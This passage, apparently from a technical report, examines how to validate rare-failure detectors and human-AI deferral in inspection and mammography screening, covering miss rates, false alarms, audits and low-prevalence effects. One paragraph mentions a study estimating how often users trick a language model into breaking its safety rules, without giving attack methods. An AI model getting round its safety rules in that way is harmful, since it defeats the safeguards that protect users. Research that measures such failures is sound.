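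Copies can also mislead in a way that correcting for correlation does not fix. In an exercise in 2019 and 2020, twelve teams searched data files containing 66 virtual flaws, more than the recommended 60. The organisers had made these from recordings of six flaws in one mock-up and some small cracks grown in separate plates. The estimated probability of detection was much better than in trials on real test pieces, and Meyer and Holmes do not consider it realistic. They suspect that the original recordings were too good. The people who made them knew where each flaw was and had tuned the scan to show it clearly, which nobody can do in a real inspection. Adding more flaws recorded this way would have made the estimate more precise without making it more accurate. Meyer and Holmes still consider virtual flaws useful for planning a study, for instance to work out how many flaws it needs.

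### A thousand false alarms for 20 failures

Harmless records are plentiful, so the false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate than the miss rate. Its consequences are less obvious. If a detector raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless records in the running example, it produces about 1,000 of them, against at most 20 true alarms. Even if it finds every failure, only about 2% of its alarms are real. For a base rate $\pi$, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of real alarms is

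$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02%, the same as the base rate.

The cost of the 1,000 false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. In a one-sided screen, the expert reads those records, which costs 1,000 units at the prices used earlier. If the system declares the failures itself, the false alarms cost 10,000 units, as much as ten missed failures.

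Accuracy hides the problem here too. This detector is right on 99% of records, which is less often than a system that clears everything.

The usual alternative to accuracy is the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The detection rate is a share of failures and the false-alarm rate is a share of non-failures, so the curve looks the same whether there are 20 failures or 20,000. At the point on the curve where a detector finds 95% of failures with a 1% false-alarm rate, 91% of alarms are real if the base rate is 10%, but only 2% are real at the base rate in the example.

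Summarising the curve by the area beneath it makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 harmless records score higher than all 20 failures, and every other harmless record scores lower. The area is 0.99 out of 1, yet the first 1,000 alarms are all false. The detector is still usable for screening records for an expert, who will see all 20 failures by reading the 3,000 highest-scoring records, but it is useless for a system that acts on its own alarms. The number of failures among the records that the expert has time to read is more informative than the area.

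False-alarm rates also depend on what counts as one case. In the international weld trial, the analysts divided defect-free material into 25 mm lengths and found false calls in 21 of 844, or 2.5%. With 100 mm lengths, the same 21 false calls could have given a rate of nearly 10%. Two detectors' false-alarm rates are comparable only if their makers used the same unit. Counting false alarms per weld avoids having to choose a length.

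A high false-alarm rate can also inflate the detection rate. A detector that marked half of all records at random would, on average, catch half of the failures. Any claim about detection therefore needs to include the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

### Simulating rare misses

An engineer with a realistic simulator can test a detector on as many artificial cases as computing time allows. If the detector misses a simulated flaw with probability $q$, estimating $q$ to within about 10% takes $100/q$ simulations. When $q$ is one in 100,000, that is 10 million simulations.

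Subset simulation reduces this number by approaching the rare event in steps. The engineer runs perhaps 20,000 random simulations and scores each one by how close the detector came to a miss. The procedure keeps the closest 10% and makes small random changes to them until there are again 20,000 cases, all at least as close to a miss as the cutoff. It then takes the closest 10% of those, and so on, until misses are common. If that takes five steps, each with a probability of one in ten, the estimate is

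$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1=10^{-5}$$

and the whole procedure has used about 100,000 simulations instead of 10 million.

The score is difficult to design because someone has to define what "close to a miss" means. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a neural network's internal representation of each case, and give a higher score to cases whose representations are nearer to those of known failures. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, estimating how often random disturbances would make a classifier misread a digit. The true average was 0.403%, and their estimates were between 0.402% and 0.403%, while ordinary subset simulation gave 0.96%. This accuracy is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would estimate probabilities of one in a million. A probability of 0.4% is high enough to check by plain sampling, which is how they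 knew the true average.

The method needs labelled failures to define the score, and in harder problems it needs them again to correct the result. Wang and colleagues also estimated how often users would trick a language model into breaking its safety rules. There the procedure estimated the probability of a substitute event, and they multiplied it by a correction factor:

$$C=\frac{\text{share of substitute events that are real failures}}{\text{share of real failures that the substitute event includes}}$$

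When a factor fitted to one style of attack was used on another, the estimate was off by about 42%. Refitting the factor on labelled examples of the new style reduced the error to 2.9%. An engineer with few recorded failures has little data for refitting. The denominator is itself a detection rate, so estimating it runs into the same sample-size problem.

*SCARCE* provides a mathematical guarantee against overestimation. With 95% confidence, its estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. So if the estimate is one in a million, the true probability is unlikely to be below one in 20 million. But a safety engineer needs to know how far above one in a million the true probability might be, and the guarantee sets no limit on that.

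Any such estimate also describes how the detector performs on simulated flaws rather than on real ones in the plant. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, points out that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. The same limitation applies here, so an accurate probability of missing simulated cracks is useful only to the extent that those cracks resemble real ones.

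### Earlier evidence and years without a known miss

Bayesian statistics lets the engineer count evidence from before the test. The engineer starts with a prior belief about the detection rate and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, a perfect score on $n$ failures leaves a probability of $P^{n+1}$ that the true rate is below $P$. The engineer then needs 28 failures to show a detection rate of at least 90%, one fewer than before. If the detector also caught 20 out of 20 failures in earlier trials, and the engineer counts them in full, 8 new failures are enough.

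For demanding claims, the reduction is small. The engineer would still need 278 new failures to show a 99% detection rate. The earlier hits should also count in full only if they came from the same sort of flaws. Twenty saw cuts in a mock-up count for less than 20 cracks in a reactor head, and there is no formula for how much less.

A stronger prior could justify confidence in a 99.9% detection rate after a perfect score on 20 failures, but that confidence would come mostly from the prior. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1% has a 98% chance of a perfect score. With a miss rate of 1% the chance is still 82%, and with 20% it is about 1%. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the miss rate is below 20%, but almost no evidence that it is 0.1% rather than 1%.

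Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made this argument about software that runs for a long time without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time $t_0$ without failure will last a further time $t$ with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is 50%. An observer must already have seen a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini also consider a developer whose methods have always produced good systems. If all eight earlier systems succeeded, the expected chance that the ninth will succeed is only $9/10$, even assuming it resembles the others.

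For an inspection model, time in service is even less informative, because the model can miss a failure only when there is one. At a plant with two flaws a year, the model would have to catch every flaw for about 15 years to show a detection rate of 90%, and for about 150 years to show 99%. Fifty such plants could together provide the 299 flaws in three years, if the flaws were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini could also assume that someone would notice when the software failed. The operator of a screening system can't assume that, so a log with no recorded failures is hardly evidence that the system works unless somebody audits the cases it cleared. The next section covers these audits.

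### The limits argued in 1993, and some replies

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test aircraft software directly against a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, ten copies running continuously would take over 114,000 years on average to produce a single failure. Finding and repairing faults during testing did not make the target achievable. Littlewood and Strigini help explain why with the example of a system whose estimated mean time between failures rose less than fourfold as testers repaired it, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Common faults show up early, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less.

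Using two detectors could reduce the number of flaws needed for testing, but Butler and Finelli object that this requires separate evidence that the detectors' misses are independent. If each detector misses 1% of flaws and the misses are independent, both miss the same flaw only once in 10,000. Testing each detector on 299 flaws, which can be the same 299 for both, would then seem to support a claim that should take about 30,000 flaws to support. Butler and Finelli give the example of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if they were independent. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, separate teams wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million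 inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that are seldom needed and quick to test. If software receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. An inspection model comes close to this case, since it can reread years of recordings in a short time. But rereading the same 20 failures produces no new ones, so faster testing doesn't fix the shortage of failures. A simulator can generate more, but they may not match real failures.

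*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at the pair's earlier paper, makes much the same point. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of telling whether each answer is right. In inspection, this often means using another inspector or cutting the item open. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limit on what testing can show that others had attributed to them. How much a test can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, and an operator with more money for testing can support a stronger claim.

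If they rewrote the paper, the main change would probably be more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a claim, given the doubts about its evidence and assumptions. They also point out that efforts to avoid, remove or rule out bugs are evidence that a program has no faults, not that it has a particular failure rate. Such evidence seems promising for a short program in a reactor's protection system, but it is little use for a learned detector, because nobody expects one to be free of errors. The National Academies committee says that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect.

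In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions the requirement itself. The question is fair for inspection, where clearing a record is dangerous only if there is a flaw and nothing else catches it in time. A detector that misses 1% of flaws, at a base rate of 0.02%, wrongly clears one record in 500,000. The operator needs 299 flaws to support the 1% figure, and collecting them is difficult but takes far less than 100,000 years of testing. However, the argument depends on a well-measured base rate and on later checks not failing for the same reason as the detector. A second inspection that uses the same model may well miss the same crack.

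According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, even though it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In slides from 2025, Strigini (*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*) describes the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong". This is a good reason to state a claim together with the number of independent failures behind it.

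Even a test with enough failures covers only the kinds of failure it includes. At least half of future failures in the running example may be of new kinds, by Turing and Good's estimate. If exactly half are, a perfect score on 299 independent failures of known kinds shows a 99% detection rate only for the half that are of known kinds. This guarantees a detection rate of only 49.5% overall, because the detector might miss every failure of a new kind.

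The National Academies committee suggests estimating the rest by holding back some known kinds of novelty, training on more and more of the others, and extending the resulting curve. The estimate is valid only if the known novelties represent future ones, which the committee concludes nobody can check before the system is in use.

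## How can the model and the expert be validated together?

A failure can get past the joint system in two ways. The model may clear it, or the model may hand it over and the expert may dismiss it. The joint miss rate adds the two:

$$P(\text{cleared}\mid\text{failure})+P(\text{handed over}\mid\text{failure})\times P(\text{expert misses}\mid\text{failure, handed over})$$

In the running example, this gives the same 10% as before:

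$$\frac{1}{20}+\frac{19}{20}\times\frac{1}{19}=\frac{2}{20}=10\%$$

The formula also works for two-sided deferral, where a failure the model declares on its own counts as found. With only 20 failures, the true joint miss rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

The last term is the hard one to measure because it is the expert's miss rate on the failures that this particular model defers, mixed in with the other cases it defers. An ordinary proficiency test measures the expert's miss rate on flaws that someone else selected.

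### Two good test results can hide a worse joint one

Suppose an engineer tests the model and the expert separately on the same 20 failures. The model clears one, and the expert, reading all 20, misses two. A one-sided screen loses every failure that either of them misses, so the joint system misses two failures (10%) if the expert also missed the one the model cleared, and three (15%) otherwise. The separate miss rates are the same in both cases, 5% for the model and 10% for the expert.

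When the model screens cases for the expert, it helps if both miss the same failures, because clearing a failure that the expert would have missed anyway causes no extra loss. Shared misses are harmful when either of two detectors can raise the alarm, as in Butler and Finelli's argument.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study of 13,896 mammography examinations, reports real counts of this kind. It included 949 cancers that radiologists found at screening and 305 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between a negative result and the next screening round. The researchers calculated what would happen if software removed the 54% of examinations that it scored from 1 to 5 out of 10.

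| | Software clears | Software hands over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 15 | 934 | 949 |
| Interval cancers | 74 | 231 | 305 |
| Total | 89 | 1,165 | 1,254 |

The software clears 7.1% of the cancers, and the radiologists missed 24.3%. If their misses were independent, the joint system would miss 29.7%. The actual figure is 320 of 1,254, or 25.5%, because the radiologists also missed 74 of the cancers that the software clears. This figure assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations exactly as they did before.

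They may not, which is the other reason separate figures don't give the joint one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Written case histories are very different from ultrasonic echoes, but nobody could have calculated the 76% from the 74% and the 92%. The next section covers what changes an expert's judgment.

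Testing the whole chain at once also makes better use of scarce failures. If the model and the expert each pass a separate test on 29 failures without a miss, each has shown a miss rate of at most 10%, but their joint miss rate could still be 20%. If the chain finds all 29, its miss rate is at most 10%. However, the expert has to read those 29 under working conditions, mixed in with thousands of harmless records.

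### The effect of deferral on a single case

Even a correct joint miss rate doesn't show whether handing cases over helped. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat this as a question of cause and effect, like the effect of a drug. Each case $i$ has two potential outcomes. $T_i(0)$ is the result if the model decides and $T_i(1)$ the result if the expert does, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect of handing the case over is

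$$\tau_i=T_i(1)-T_i(0)$$

It is 1 if the expert corrects the model, −1 if the expert spoils a right answer, and 0 if deferral makes no difference.

A model can usually produce an answer for every case, including those the system hands to the expert. An engineer can therefore compare the expert's result with the model's on each handed-over case. In medicine, nobody can make this comparison for a single patient, who either takes the drug or doesn't. Palomba and colleagues call the average difference between the two results the average treatment effect on the deferred. Multiplied by the deferral rate, it equals the whole system's gain in accuracy over the model alone, so a large effect on a few cases can look negligible in the overall figure.

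Suppose that without an expert the plant would have treated all 3,000 handed-over records as failures. The expert corrects the model on 2,951 harmless records and spoils its answer on one failure, so the average effect on accuracy is

$$\frac{2951-1}{3000}\approx +98\text{ percentage points}$$

On the 19 failures alone, deferral lowers accuracy by 1 in 19, or about 5 percentage points, because the expert misses one more failure than the model. That miss could matter more than any other change, but it barely affects overall accuracy. The framework can also use other measures of success, and cost is a better one. At the prices given earlier, deferral avoids 29,510 units of false alarms but adds 1,000 for the missed failure and 3,000 for the expert's reviews, a net saving of about 8.5 units per deferred record.

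### An estimate at the threshold

The calculation fails when one of the two answers is missing. Palomba and colleagues give the example of an owner who won't show an outside auditor what the model would have answered on the cases it handed over. In their other example, which is closer to inspection, a hospital where doctors used to diagnose everyone lets a model diagnose some of the patients and wants to know what effect the change has had. It has the model's answers for those patients but not the doctors'. Similarly, a plant where analysts used to read every record doesn't have their answers for the cases the model now clears.

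It is unsafe to infer how experts would decide cases they haven't reviewed from their decisions on the cases they have. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that fraud analysts see the cases where the model is unsure, so their record on those cases is a poor guide to how they would handle the rest.

Palomba and colleagues instead use regression discontinuity, a method that goes back to a 1960 study of public recognition and scholarships. Cases just above and just below the deferral threshold $\kappa$ should be nearly alike, except that the expert decides the first group and the model the second. With $K$ for the deferral score, the effect at the threshold is the jump in average results:

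$$\tau_{RD}=\lim_{k\to\kappa^+}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]-\lim_{k\to\kappa^-}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]$$

Software fits a line to the cases on each side of the threshold, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and measures the gap between the two lines at the threshold. A positive gap is a reason to hand over more cases, and a negative gap is a reason to hand over fewer.

The method assumes that neither the model's accuracy nor the expert's would jump at the threshold if the same one of them decided the cases on both sides. An expert who takes more care over handed-over cases would break this assumption. Nobody can test it directly, because the necessary answers are the missing ones, but three checks can expose a violation:

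- The number of cases should not jump at the threshold. If technicians rescanned records that scored slightly too high, for instance, scores would pile up just below it.
- Cases on the two sides should not differ in features that deferral could not have changed.
- The same calculation at made-up thresholds should not produce effects, although a jump elsewhere only casts doubt on the assumption.

### Galaxies, X-rays and hostile messages

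Palomba and colleagues tried both approaches with seven deferral methods on one synthetic dataset and four real ones. For the most accurate method on each dataset, the effect of deferring to the expert was larger when the system deferred fewer cases. When it deferred every case, the expert improved accuracy by 10 percentage points on the synthetic data, 2 on small photographs and 2 on hostile messages. When it deferred only about 10% of cases, the gains on those cases were 42 points on the synthetic data, 27 on the photographs and 30 on the messages.

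Galaxy photographs were an exception, where the human did worse than the model when the system handed over more than about 30% of the images. But the "true" answer was the majority vote of 30 volunteers, and the "expert" was one of those volunteers picked at random. This would be a bad definition of truth for rare failures, because a volunteer who noticed something that most of the others overlooked would have counted as wrong.

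On chest X-rays, deferral significantly improved accuracy for men, by up to 26 points, but not for women. The study may have missed a smaller benefit for women, so Palomba and colleagues go too far in concluding that deferral benefits male patients and not female ones. The test set had about 880 X-rays, of which a system that defers 20% would send about 176 to the expert, men and women together. The paper also sets a very strict significance level (p below 0.000075) to allow for its 665 tests, and a real but smaller effect could fail to reach it.

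At the threshold, the method worked as intended on the synthetic data. It gave an effect of −36 points when the system handed over 80% of cases and +49 points when it handed over 40%, and the system was most accurate between those two rates. On the real data, most effects were not significant, partly because the test sets were small. These datasets have thousands of cases and no rare class comparable to a crack in a reactor head.

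### Both methods with 20 failures

Averaging over the handed-over cases requires knowing the true state of each one. A plant usually learns this only when the expert reports a failure and somebody investigates. When the expert dismisses a real failure, the log lists it as a harmless record that the expert judged correctly. In the running example, the log would contain 18 failures, all of them found, and the effect on failures would appear to be zero instead of −5 points. The plant could find the missed failures only by examining the dismissed records again.

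The threshold method does worse. Suppose that one in 1,000 records near the threshold contains a failure. The model clears them all and is right on 99.9%, while an expert with a 1% false-alarm rate is right on about 99%. The estimated effect of handing these records over is a 0.9-point drop in accuracy, which suggests handing over fewer, even though the expert would catch nearly every failure that the model clears.

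Counting only missed failures fixes that but leaves too little data. If both sides have equal numbers of records and the expert's side has no misses, the model's side needs at least six for the difference to be statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a six-to-zero split, in either direction, once in 32 times. Finding six misses would require about 6,000 cleared records near the threshold, all with known true states, but the whole system hands over only 3,000 records per inspection. Even a precise result would apply only to failures that score near the threshold.

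### Auditing the cleared cases

Both approaches lack information about most of the cleared cases, and the direct remedy is to review a random sample of them. Palomba and colleagues reject methods that rely on random deferral as impractical and unethical. Their objection is fair where random deferral would leave risky cases without an expert, but an audit only adds reviews of cases that nobody would otherwise have seen.

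Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that somebody examines record $i$. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate, named after a paper from 1952, counts each failure found with the weight $1/\pi_i$:

$$\hat F=\sum_{\text{failures found}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

This is inverse-probability weighting. A failure that had a one in ten chance of being in the audit counts as ten failures. Handed-over records have $\pi_i=1$ and count once. Palomba and colleagues note that dividing a system's overall accuracy gain by its deferral rate is a weighting of the same type. Without an audit, $\pi_i$ is zero for every cleared record, so no weight can make up for their absence from the sample.

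If an auditor draws 1,000 of the 97,000 cleared records, $\pi_i$ is 1 in 97, so the single cleared failure has a 1% chance of being drawn. If it is drawn, the estimate is 97 cleared failures, and the joint miss rate appears to be 84%. Otherwise the estimate is zero, and the joint miss rate appears to be 5%. Over many audits, the estimated number of cleared failures averages to the correct value of one, but no single audit gives that value.

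An audit that finds no failures also rules out very little. At 95% confidence, the model could still have cleared about 290 failures, in which case the joint system would have missed 94% of all failures. If the model had cleared 21 failures, the audit would have had a 20% chance of finding at least one. If it had cleared only one, the auditor would have to examine 95% of the cleared records to have a 95% chance of finding it, which would defeat the purpose of the screen.

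An auditor can do better by sampling unevenly, for example by drawing 500 of the 1,000 reviews from the 2,000 cleared records closest to the threshold and the other 500 from the remaining 95,000.

| Audit and position of the failure | Chance of finding it | Estimate if found |
|---|---|---|
| Even audit, anywhere | 1.0% | 97 |
| Uneven audit, among the 2,000 | 25% | 4 |
| Uneven audit, among the 95,000 | 0.5% | 190 |

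For one failure, the variance of the estimate is $1/\pi-1$. This is 96 under the even audit. Under the uneven audit, it is 3 if the failure is among the 2,000 and 189 if it is not. The uneven audit therefore has lower variance only if at least half of the cleared failures are among the 2,000. That is plausible for weak echoes of familiar cracks. For unfamiliar flaws, the auditor could choose the 2,000 with a novelty trigger instead of the model's score.

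The auditor can miss failures too, and the formula counts any missed failure as harmless. An engineer can at least estimate how often the auditor misses failures by mixing virtual flaws into the audit.

### Four other ways to find the misses

An audit takes one reader's judgment as the truth. Other designs rely on different evidence.

| Design | What it can reveal | What it takes as the truth |
|---|---|---|
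| Shadow trial: the model runs alongside people who read everything, and its answers have no effect | The deferral rate in real use, and the known failures that the model would clear | What the people found |
| Seeded cases: an engineer hides virtual flaws among the real records | Misses by the model and by the expert during normal work | The list of inserted flaws |
| Blind test: the joint system examines test pieces whose flaws only the organisers know | Misses on physical flaws, including those caused by a poor scan | The manufacturing record, or what cutting the piece open shows |
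| Later follow-up: the operator waits to see which failures appear | Real failures that the whole system missed | What later inspections, leaks or breakdowns bring to light |

Shadow trials are safe because they run the software on real cases without influencing care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports one in which Google's mammography software ran on 9,266 cases at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service. The new data differed enough from the 115,973 mammograms in the earlier retrospective test that the software needed a new threshold.

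However, a shadow trial can't show how experts would read the smaller set of cases the model would defer, because they are still reading everything. It also makes the model look better than it is if the experts' findings are the only ground truth. In the Norwegian data, the software cleared 1.6% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but 24.3% of the interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings.

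Seeding tests both stages at once. If an engineer inserts 60 virtual flaws, and the model clears three and the expert dismisses another three, then the joint miss rate is 10% and the engineer knows where each miss occurred. The result only applies to flaws like the inserted ones, and 60 copies of a few cracks provide much less evidence than 60 different flaws. The 57 inserted flaws that reach the expert would also raise the share of flaws in the handed-over cases from 0.6% to about 2.5%, and the expert may look harder when flaws are more common. Spreading the inserted flaws over many inspections reduces this effect. Someone must also remove them before the final report, or the plant could repair sound metal.

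Blind tests use physical flaws and require no assumption about how a copied echo behaves. But the participants know they are being tested, and mock-ups contain few flaws.

Of the designs in the table, only later follow-up can reveal a real failure of an unexpected kind that both the model and the expert missed. But a failure that appears later was not necessarily visible earlier. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. An operator who counted all 119 as misses would overstate the readers' errors roughly threefold. Radiologists who know that a cancer developed may also notice signs they would have passed over in routine work, so even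 37 could be too many.

Inspection engineers can do the same with archived recordings, as reviewers did with the missed flaws at Shearon Harris and Palisades. If a crack shows up in the old data, the original inspection missed it. If it doesn't show up, the crack may have grown since the original scan, or the scan may have been poor.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has enough participants to run a randomised trial and count the cancers that appear later. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. The software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues,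 January 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
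| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its target. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41), although Lund University and ecancer both present the result as 12% fewer interval cancers. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

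The rise in the share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 420 on record and the other group had 355. The AI group's reduction in interval cancers therefore does not account for most of the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Some of the rest would probably have surfaced after the two years of follow-up, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

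MASAI also did not test a one-sided screen. About 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so the software replaced many second readings. But at least one radiologist read every examination, and the software never cleared a woman by itself. The first term in the formula for the joint miss rate was therefore zero by design, and that is the term with the least evidence for a reactor-head screen.

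### Why a plant cannot repeat it

MASAI's conclusion depends on 175 interval cancers. Suppose 50 plants each have two flaws a year and miss 10% of them. With 25 plants in each group, each group would miss five flaws a year and need about 18 years to reach 90, roughly half of MASAI's total. Randomising single records instead of plants would not help, because neighbouring records show the same flaw and the number of flaws would not change.

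Researchers would also have to find the flaws that were missed. A woman with an interval cancer sees a doctor, who records the diagnosis, but a missed crack may stay hidden for years, or leave the plant unnoticed when someone replaces the part. A safety trial should not depend on waiting for cracks to leak, and a regulator would be very unlikely to agree in advance to 20% more missed cracks.

A plant does have the recordings, so different analysts can read the same reactor head with and without the screen. This paired comparison needs no randomisation of plants, and only the failures that one method finds and the other misses affect the result. Suppose each inspection has 20 failures, and analysts with the screen find two that the others miss but miss one that the others find. It would take roughly 70 such disagreements, or 23 inspections, for a good chance of showing that the screen is better.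 Because failures that both methods miss don't affect the result, the comparison could show which method finds more flaws but not how many remain in the metal.

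## How well do experts judge the cases they are handed?

Most deferral methods treat the expert's accuracy as fixed and already measured. The running example does too, assuming an expert who misses about 5% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless records. A plant would usually take such figures from a proficiency test in which many specimens contain flaws. At work, the expert knows that they see only records with high model scores, and only 19 of those 3,000 records (0.6%) contain a failure.

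### Harder cases

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that classifies whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contain an animal. Individual volunteers had labelled a broad set of these images with about 96% accuracy. The system deferred roughly 1% of images. The model's own labels were correct for 97.8% of the images the system kept, but only 57.7% of those it deferred.

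The researchers showed 80 deferred images to 198 lay participants. Without any message about the model, participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The drop from 96% is somewhat exaggerated, because these were different people and the researchers had chosen the images so that the model was wrong on half of them. But the participants also struggled with the same images as the model. When they could not see its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it classified correctly and 50.5% of the others, so their help was least useful on the images the model got wrong.

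A one-sided screen selects cases differently. It sends the expert only the records that the model scored highly. The failures among them may be easier to judge than average, while the harmless records are those that look most like failures. The expert's false-alarm rate should therefore worsen more than the miss rate. An engineer can check this by testing the expert on records that the model has handed over, mixed with seeded flaws.

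### One failure in 158 records

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this with untrained observers searching simulated luggage. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers rare. The screening service missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than six radiologists did when they later reviewed all 100 cases together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the routine miss rate at up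 to 30%. Breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, which makes it close to the inspector's situation.

Signal detection theory gives a way to describe what changes. It separates sensitivity $d'$, which is how well a person can tell failures from harmless records, from the criterion $c$, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a failure. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

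$$\text{miss rate}=\Phi\!\left(c-\tfrac{d'}{2}\right),\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\Phi\!\left(-c-\tfrac{d'}{2}\right)$$

The expert in the running example has a $d'$ of 3.97 and a $c$ of 0.34. If sensitivity stays the same, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% means $c$ has risen by 0.95. Suppose the expert's figures came from a test in which half the specimens had flaws, and that $c$ rises by the same amount at work.

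| Criterion | Misses among 19 failures | False alarms among 2,981 harmless records | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, as tested | 1.0 | 30 | about 1,250 units |
| 1.29, after the shift | 4.6 | 1.6 | about 4,650 units |

The joint miss rate would rise from 10% to 28%, although the expert could tell failures from harmless records just as well as before.

The shift is not careless. For a base rate $\pi$ among the handed-over cases, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

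$$c^*=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

If both errors are equally bad, this gives a criterion of 1.27, which produces the fewest mistakes and is almost exactly the one the shifted expert uses. But if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0.11, and the expert should raise more false alarms than in the test.

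The example borrows its shift from untrained people in a laboratory, so the size is uncertain, but the direction is much less uncertain. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Observers consistently needed more evidence to report a target when targets were rare, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was not significantly smaller in professionals than in novices. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but small studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that publication bias has inflated the average.

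Experts may miss rare flaws because they stop looking early and never weigh the evidence, as well as because they are cautious about reporting. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects as targets became rarer, and were quicker to answer that there was no target.

A screen might reduce the problem, because it raises the share of failures in front of the expert from 0.02% to 0.6%. This thirtyfold increase should help a great deal if people respond to the ratio, but hardly at all if they respond to the difference in percentage points, as the roughly straight-line trend in Caruso and colleagues' data suggests. The data can't settle this, because most of their low-prevalence conditions had between 2% and 5% targets and few had below 1%.

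### When people do worse on the common class

In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the criterion shifted much more when observers were told after each image whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirms that there was no target, which reinforces the expectation that there never is one. Inspectors seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much their criterion shifts.

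An experiment without feedback even found the reverse, with people doing worse on whichever class was common. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays with a rare condition, and all three handed over a disproportionate share of the rare class. To test whether a lopsided set of deferred cases affects people, they then had 226 lay participants sort 150 deferred galaxy photographs into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants correctly classified 62% of the smooth galaxies when these made up 90% of the photographs, 72% when the mix was even, and 79% when only 10% were smooth.

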